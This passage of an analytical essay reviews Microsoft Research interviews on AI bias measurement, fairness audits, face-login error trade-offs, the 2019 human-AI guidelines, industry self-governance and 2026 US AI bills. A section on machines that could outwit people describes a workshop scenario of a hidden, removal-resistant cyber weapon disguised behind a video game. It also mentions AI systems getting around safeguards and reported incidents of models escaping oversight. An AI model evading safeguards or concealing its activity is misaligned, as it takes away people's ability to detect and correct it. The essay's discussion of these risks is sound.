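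Amershi did not answer the worry about adding new biases, and a 2026 study gives it some support. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 language models pairs of job applications that were identical except for a typically Black or typically White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved applications with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with real employers. None of the later models significantly favored White names, and nine of the 13 favored Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most later models favored women.

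Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when aligning the models, though they did not test the cause. Overcorrection is still a poor reason to leave a system alone, since the uncorrected model was biased too. It is also avoidable, because GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Amershi's reply about math is stronger. She said that people decide what the math does, that the data is limited, and that the math keeps errors low without eliminating them. A system can therefore be wrong even if every calculation is right. An algorithm set to maximize average accuracy will correctly pick the first model in the table above, and 100 people will get predictions no better than a coin toss. In a real case Wallach described to Charrington, search engines that aimed for clicks showed pictures of children for "boy" and of grown women for "girl".

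Developers can also train a model for both accuracy and a small gap between groups. Wallach had worked on software for this, but she warned that the usual "fairness metrics" measure only parity, not justice or due process. Scores on these metrics can even improve when a model gets worse. Cutting the first model's accuracy to 50% for everyone would close the gap completely without helping anyone. In her view, people's decisions can introduce unfairness at any stage, starting with the choice of task, and sometimes the right decision is not to build the system.

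### People who stay out of the data

After Nushi described the celebrity photographs, Huizinga raised a problem with collecting data that represents everybody. Photographs of celebrities are easy to get, but many other people refuse, in her words, to have their picture "in anybody's data set". Their refusal takes away the variety that an accurate model needs. Nushi agreed that collecting data ethically was in tension with accuracy, and said that researchers and industry needed to think hard about a standard process. She did not say what the process should be or who should compromise.

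It was one of Huizinga's best questions, because the groups a system serves badly may have good reasons to stay out of its data. People the police already watch too closely, for example, gain little from more accurate face recognition.

Kamar had made a related point in 2018, when Huizinga asked her about self-governance and regulation. She warned that privacy rules written without AI experts could make bias worse, because if companies do not collect demographic data about their users, it becomes "impossible" to detect how a system affects different groups. The difficulty is real, though her employer had an obvious interest in that argument. Wallach's study of practitioners combined 35 interviews with a survey of another 267 people. She told Charrington that many teams had no access to attributes such as race or gender, although most research on fairness assumed that they did. Charrington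 added that the law often forbids using such data in the decisions themselves.

"Impossible" is too strong, however. Gao and colleagues tested for racial bias with invented applicants, so they didn't need to know any user's race. Tests that do need real people need far fewer than training does. A thousand volunteers from one group are enough to measure a system's accuracy for that group to within about 3 percentage points, and a company can ask for their consent and pay them. Huizinga's problem remains for training data.

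### Measuring bias in language models

All of these methods assume that somebody can tell when a system has made an error. That is fairly easy with faces and much harder with a chatbot that writes essays. In the 2025 Microsoft Research episode that Wortman Vaughan hosted, Wallach said that tests of generative AI are supposed to measure things like "harmful content", which are more abstract than the accuracy of a prediction. Social scientists have the same trouble measuring democracy or personality, and she wanted AI researchers to borrow their methods.

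Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels: the broad concept, an exact definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot demeans social groups. It first has to decide which groups to include and what counts as demeaning. It might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list patterns such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The score is the number of times these patterns occur. Next the company chooses who will do the counting, perhaps linguists, members of the groups or cheaper online workers, and writes instructions for them. Finally it checks whether the results make sense. A colleague might point out that the list leaves out common slurs.

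In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, an earlier version of the paper, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) complained that AI researchers seem to jump straight from the broad concept to the instrument for measuring it. Writing the definition down lets people who can't read code object to it. One could object here that simple addition counts a mild comparison as much as a vicious one. The paper argues for a method but does not show that it produces better tests.

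There is now good evidence that the problem is real. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests for gender bias about occupations on the same ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight tests detected bias. The other two, which are widely cited and use direct questions about stereotypes, detected almost none because most of the models have learned to answer neutrally.

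The eight tests did not agree on which models were the most biased. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, their agreement was 0.07, no better than chance. They also disagreed on the direction of the bias. When models had to choose between two equally good candidates, they mostly favored women. When they wrote freely or had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, they followed the old stereotypes. Guey and colleagues then added six weaker models, in case the first ten were too similar to rank, and the tests still disagreed. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions, so the study can't rule out some weak agreement. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and buyers have begun to ask which model scores best. With tests that disagree this much, a seller could pick the one that makes its model look good.

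Nushi's warning about averages still applies. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) summarizes a study from November in which six language models wrote 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations. When models screened the applications, the average gap between men and women was close to zero. Women did worse in some occupations dominated by men and better in some dominated by women, and these differences largely canceled out. Gao and colleagues report a single gender gap for each model across all their job postings, so a gap of zero could hide the same pattern.

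## Responsible practice and who answers for harm

Amershi based her account of responsible AI on the fact that testing cannot remove all of a model's errors before the product goes on sale. In the Microsoft Research transcript, she told Huizinga that some AI failures are unavoidable, so developers should plan for them. Huizinga was surprised ("Wait…!"), and Amershi gave the example of a program that looks at people's faces to decide who may log in.

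A face-login program compares the face at the camera with a stored picture, scores the match, and lets in anyone who scores above a threshold. A *false positive* lets in an impostor, and a *false negative* shuts out the owner. A tired owner in bad light may score lower than her own sister, so no threshold admits every owner and keeps out every impostor. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors, but also more owners.

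Suppose owners try to log in 10,000 times and impostors 100 times. At a lax setting, the program rejects 1% of the owners' attempts and accepts 5% of the impostors' attempts. At a strict setting, it rejects 5% of the owners' attempts and accepts 1% of the impostors' attempts.

| Setting | Owners shut out | Impostors let in | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 100 | 5 | 99% |
| Strict | 500 | 1 | 95% |

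A developer who cares only about accuracy will choose the lax setting. Amershi wanted the choice to depend on what each error does to the user, and she thought letting in an intruder was much worse than giving an owner trouble. The strict setting keeps out 4 more intruders but shuts out 400 more owners, so it is better only if one break-in does more harm than 100 lockouts. That is easier to believe for a bank account than for a music app.

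Good design can also make lockouts less disruptive. Amershi said owners should have another way in that doesn't rely on face recognition. With a passcode, a lockout delays the owner by only a few seconds, so the company can make face recognition stricter. The passcode has to be hard to guess, since impostors can try it too. Developers also still have to test the program on each group of users. If most of the 500 lockouts happen to people with dark skin, the passcode will get them in, but they will still have bought a worse product than everyone else.

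Amershi said a system can fail even when it performs exactly as its developers expected. A doctor who overestimates a system's abilities, for example, may rely on it too much and harm a patient. Huizinga asked whether the remedy was to educate people up front. Amershi said nobody reads documentation, and suggested showing users examples of what the system does well and giving them controls to adjust. She said people who are involved in the process are more willing to keep using a system after it breaks down. That benefits the company, but it doesn't address the doctor's overreliance.

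### Eighteen guidelines

Amershi and 12 co-authors, including Nushi and Horvitz, had already tried to write advice that would suit almost any AI product. Amershi said Microsoft's designers were struggling because the usual rules didn't fit AI. One of those rules is that software should behave consistently, but AI may respond differently to two users, or to the same user on different days.

For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) collected 168 recommendations from companies, articles and research papers. They sorted these into 35 ideas, then cut the list to 20 by removing ideas that were too vague ("build trust"), too narrow or not really about AI. Eleven team members tried out the 20 on real products and revised them into 18. Next, 49 designers, researchers and other practitioners looked for examples of each guideline in 20 popular products, such as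 voice assistants and navigation apps. Finally, 11 experts checked the wording of the guidelines that had confused people.

The guidelines cover the whole time a person uses a product. At the start, the product should make clear what it can do and how well. When it is wrong, the user should be able to dismiss or correct it easily, and find out why it did what it did. Later, it should notify the user when its abilities change.

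The 49 practitioners found 313 cases of products following a guideline and 277 of products violating one. The guidelines that products neglected most included explaining the system's behavior and saying how well it works. A user who doesn't get that information can easily make the same mistake as Amershi's doctor.

The study gives good evidence that the guidelines are relevant and mostly clear, but it didn't measure whether products that follow them do less harm. The practitioners, recruited through one large company's mailing lists, had the most trouble with the two guidelines on social norms and bias. One saw no way for a navigation app to be biased, while another noticed that it assumed every user could walk at a healthy person's speed. Amershi and colleagues concluded that testers should be diverse. They also acknowledged that a product could follow both guidelines and still damage people's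 lives or livelihoods.

The guidelines include only advice that a tester could check by looking at the product's interface. That made them practical, but it excluded Horvitz's 1999 principle that a system should choose its action in light of costs, benefits and uncertainties. Setting the threshold for a face login is this kind of choice, so the guidelines leave out the most important decision in Amershi's own example. Microsoft still promotes the guidelines on its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page, which offers a workbook for deciding which to apply first and a library of examples.

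### Calling it a failure

Huizinga raised an objection she had heard from Bill Buxton, a Microsoft designer and earlier guest, that product teams say they have no time, no money and a date to ship. Amershi replied that teams know these problems will come, so they should set aside resources for them from the beginning. She also wanted teams to call a biased or harmful result a "failure". People used to call it an "issue", which put it low on the list of things to fix. She deliberately chose "failure" because a failure is a "showstopper", and nobody would deploy a product that had one.

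This is probably good office psychology, but it clashes with the rest of her argument. If some failures are unavoidable and every failure stops the launch, no AI product can ever launch. She needed a second word, such as "error", for problems the designers planned for, as when the owner has to type a passcode. She could then keep "failure" for problems that should stop the launch, as when the owner has no other way in.

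### Machines that could outwit people

Planning for failure works when somebody notices the error and can take over. Huizinga asked Horvitz about machines that might not allow this, quoting the warning about "summoning the demon." The phrase was Elon Musk's, though neither of them named him. Horvitz replied by describing a workshop on adverse outcomes. Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn had funded it, according to New Equipment Digest's *AI Scientists Gather to Plot Doomsday Scenarios (and Solutions)* (2017).

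Participants had to propose disasters that could happen within 5 to 25 years, using technology that existed or looked possible. The proposals included stock-market manipulation and a cyber weapon that hides, resists removal and spreads beyond its target. The team defending against the weapon argued that it would need so much computing power and communication that someone would spot it. The attackers answered that they could hide the activity behind something innocent, such as an addictive video game. John Launchbury of DARPA, the US military's research agency, thought the defenders had not done well against this scenario, one of six.

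Horvitz was partly right that work on the safety of today's systems also helps with far more powerful ones, because both need careful testing, monitoring and a way for people to step in. But unlike a face-login program, which doesn't try to get around the passcode, a system that can outwit people might try to get around its safeguards. Amershi's method doesn't address this possibility.

That case is now discussed outside workshops too. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited recent incidents of AI models escaping human oversight and committing cybercrimes. Horvitz had told Huizinga, in the transcript from Microsoft Research, that if people couldn't solve the problems, "let's have a good time now and enjoy it while we can", but added that he was optimistic they could. He also said no one would stop the march of curiosity,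 and Huizinga did not ask whether anyone should slow it down.

Huizinga returned to the subject of control in the episode about Xing Xie's white paper on AI and society, asking him how to keep AI systems safe, reliable and controllable as they become more autonomous. In the Microsoft Research transcript, Xie says developers need a way to embed human values deeply in a model and then test whether they have succeeded. He had been working with philosophers and sociologists to decide which values those should be, and he admitted this was not easy.

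Xie's approach suits the harder case better than Amershi's because it tries to change what the machine will do when unsupervised. It also depends on tests, which Xie described as still in development, to distinguish a machine that behaves well from one that only appears to. He said AI was "becoming a social actor". If so, somebody has to answer for what it does, but Huizinga did not ask him who that should be.

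### Self-governance

Kamar had raised that question in 2018 but did not answer it. She said AI touches the law because we have to know who is responsible when something goes wrong. When Huizinga asked whether companies were working together on an ethical approach, Kamar pointed to the Partnership on AI, in which Microsoft and other large companies were developing best practices. Huizinga then asked about the balance between self-governance and law. According to the Microsoft Research transcript, Kamar described the industry's attitude as "Let's get things right before somebody forces us to do so." She gave her warning about privacy rules written without AI experts in the same answer.

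There is a good case for her position. No legislature can set the threshold for every face login, and the people who build one know much more about how it fails. A company can also act years before a law passes, and it can turn down business that is legal. Microsoft developed the 18 guidelines voluntarily, and any competitor can use them. The company has continued this kind of work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes an alliance with 18 universities on six continents to probe AI systems for weaknesses. It also mentions policies for sensitive interactions between people and AI, a subject Kamar said little about in 2018 except that it depends on the application.

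But Kamar's words suggest that companies behave better when they expect to be forced to. Without that threat, the public has to rely on companies' goodwill and fear of bad publicity. She also mentioned no penalty for a member of the Partnership that ignored its best practices.

Huizinga came closest to testing self-governance when she interviewed Amershi, who chaired an Aether working group on human-AI interaction. Huizinga said the group was "a little bit putting the brakes on" and asked how much influence it had on the people releasing the technology. Amershi answered that the group was partly pressing the brakes and partly the accelerator, since better methods would let Microsoft move quickly and carefully. She didn't explain the group's power beyond this metaphor, and she named no product it had stopped, delayed or changed, though she may not have been free to.

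Later events at Microsoft gave more reason to ask the question. Nushi had told Huizinga that "a lot of people" from the company's Ethics and Society team were working on Error Terrain Analysis. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off the whole team, a month after the company launched Bing Chat. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets policy, so it didn't abandon the work, but a company that can dissolve a team of internal critics can easily avoid their criticism.

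In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which puts human control above capability. The draft is much more specific than anything Amershi or Kamar described, but Microsoft wrote it and can change it.

### "An FDA for AI"

When Huizinga asked Diaz what kept him up at night, he said that people were putting new algorithms into products within days or weeks of publication, and that the people doing this were often not the ones who had run the experiments. He did not object to open science, but he wanted developers to understand an algorithm's effects before deploying it.

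His remedy was mostly education. His own computer science courses had covered little ethics, and he was glad that departments were starting to teach it. But he acknowledged that many people already building systems had never had this training, and that people can start a company without a doctorate.

Huizinga compared the situation to medicine, which has the Hippocratic Oath and systems to protect people in trials. "Even though we don't have like an FDA for AI, there's movement," she said in the Microsoft Research transcript, referring to the US agency that approves new drugs. Diaz agreed and said computer scientists could learn from experts in medical ethics. But they passed over an important difference between ethics training, which may persuade a drug maker to wait for better evidence, and the FDA, which can require it to wait. The difference matters because Diaz was worried about people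 in a hurry, who are the least likely to be persuaded.

### Misuse

In December 2019 Huizinga told Nushi that some organizations had "more nefarious purposes for AI" and weren't saying much about them, and asked what the public should be thinking about. According to the Microsoft Research transcript, Nushi suggested that anyone who buys an AI product should have to declare how and why they will use it. Huizinga observed that this was a matter for regulation and moved on to Nushi's life story.

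A declaration of intended use would help honest buyers. Nushi wanted to give users reports showing where a system works and where it doesn't, and a seller who knows the intended use can warn a buyer if the system doesn't work for it. A dishonest buyer will lie, so the seller also needs a way to discover the lie and cut the buyer off.

When Brad Smith appeared on the show in April 2020, he compared AI with Microsoft Word (Microsoft Research, 2020). He said Microsoft could not control whether somebody used Word to write a great novel or something horrible. When AI runs as a service in the company's data centers, Microsoft can impose more controls, and he thought governments and the public were right to expect it to. The argument doesn't cover models that people download and run on their own machines. Checking what customers do can also conflict with Smith's promise to protect their privacy.

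Smith most feared that people would turn Microsoft's technology into a weapon, for example by using face recognition to stop a peaceful assembly. A responsible company therefore has to refuse some sales. He had met sales teams that had worked on a deal for months before learning they couldn't close it, and he said they understood. Refusing sales goes further than anything Amershi said about her group's influence. But Smith named no customer, country or product, and Huizinga did not ask for one.

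Huizinga noticed why Smith's answer was different. She said researchers could rarely discuss such decisions because "they're making the things." That explains a lot about the other interviews, in which she asked Kamar, Diaz, Nushi and Amershi about decisions that people like Smith made.

### The law

Smith also made the clearest case for regulation of any guest. Microsoft had published six principles for AI, including fairness, transparency and accountability, and he said writing them down was the easy part. The company still had to turn them into policies, training and systems for checking compliance. When Huizinga asked about those who might be less eager to follow such principles, Smith replied that the only way to hold everyone to ethical standards was to "enact them into law". He called regulation overdue, noting that food, drugs and cars had to meet safety standards, and predicted that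 governments would regulate technology more by the end of the decade.

His prediction looks right so far, though the US Congress has been slow to act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills on the most advanced AI that were before Congress in December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. This is very close to the FDA for AI that Huizinga mentioned in 2018. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A White House task force has also given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

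The groups that wrote to the Senate in September want to go further than having companies hire auditors. They want the government to set binding standards and independent experts to do the evaluations, because they think tech companies have shown repeatedly that they "cannot be allowed to set their own rules". Smith had reached a milder version of this conclusion six years earlier, that voluntary principles do little about companies that don't adopt them.

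Approval before release would address Diaz's worry about haste, but it would do less about harm that depends on where and how people use a model. Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said at Stanford in February 2026 that a medical model trained at one hospital often fails at another, so hospitals need to test it on their own patients. According to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026), he also said that companies producing AI models would at some point "become like electric power companies". The newspaper took him to mean that these companies can't guarantee safety in every use.

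The headline calls this a demand for governance, but the article doesn't quote Horvitz asking for any particular law. The comparison also somewhat favors his employer. A power company doesn't decide how a toaster behaves, but a model's maker has considerable control over what the model will and won't do for a customer. A better division of responsibility would hold the hospital responsible for using a model it hadn't tested on its own patients, and the maker responsible for faults it could have found before the sale.

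Kamar and Amershi both wanted industry and government to write the rules together. A draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October 2026 shows the danger in this. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, one of the three bills in Congress, and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Regulators need the expertise Kamar had in mind, but they can get it by questioning a company's engineers, without letting the company draft the law.
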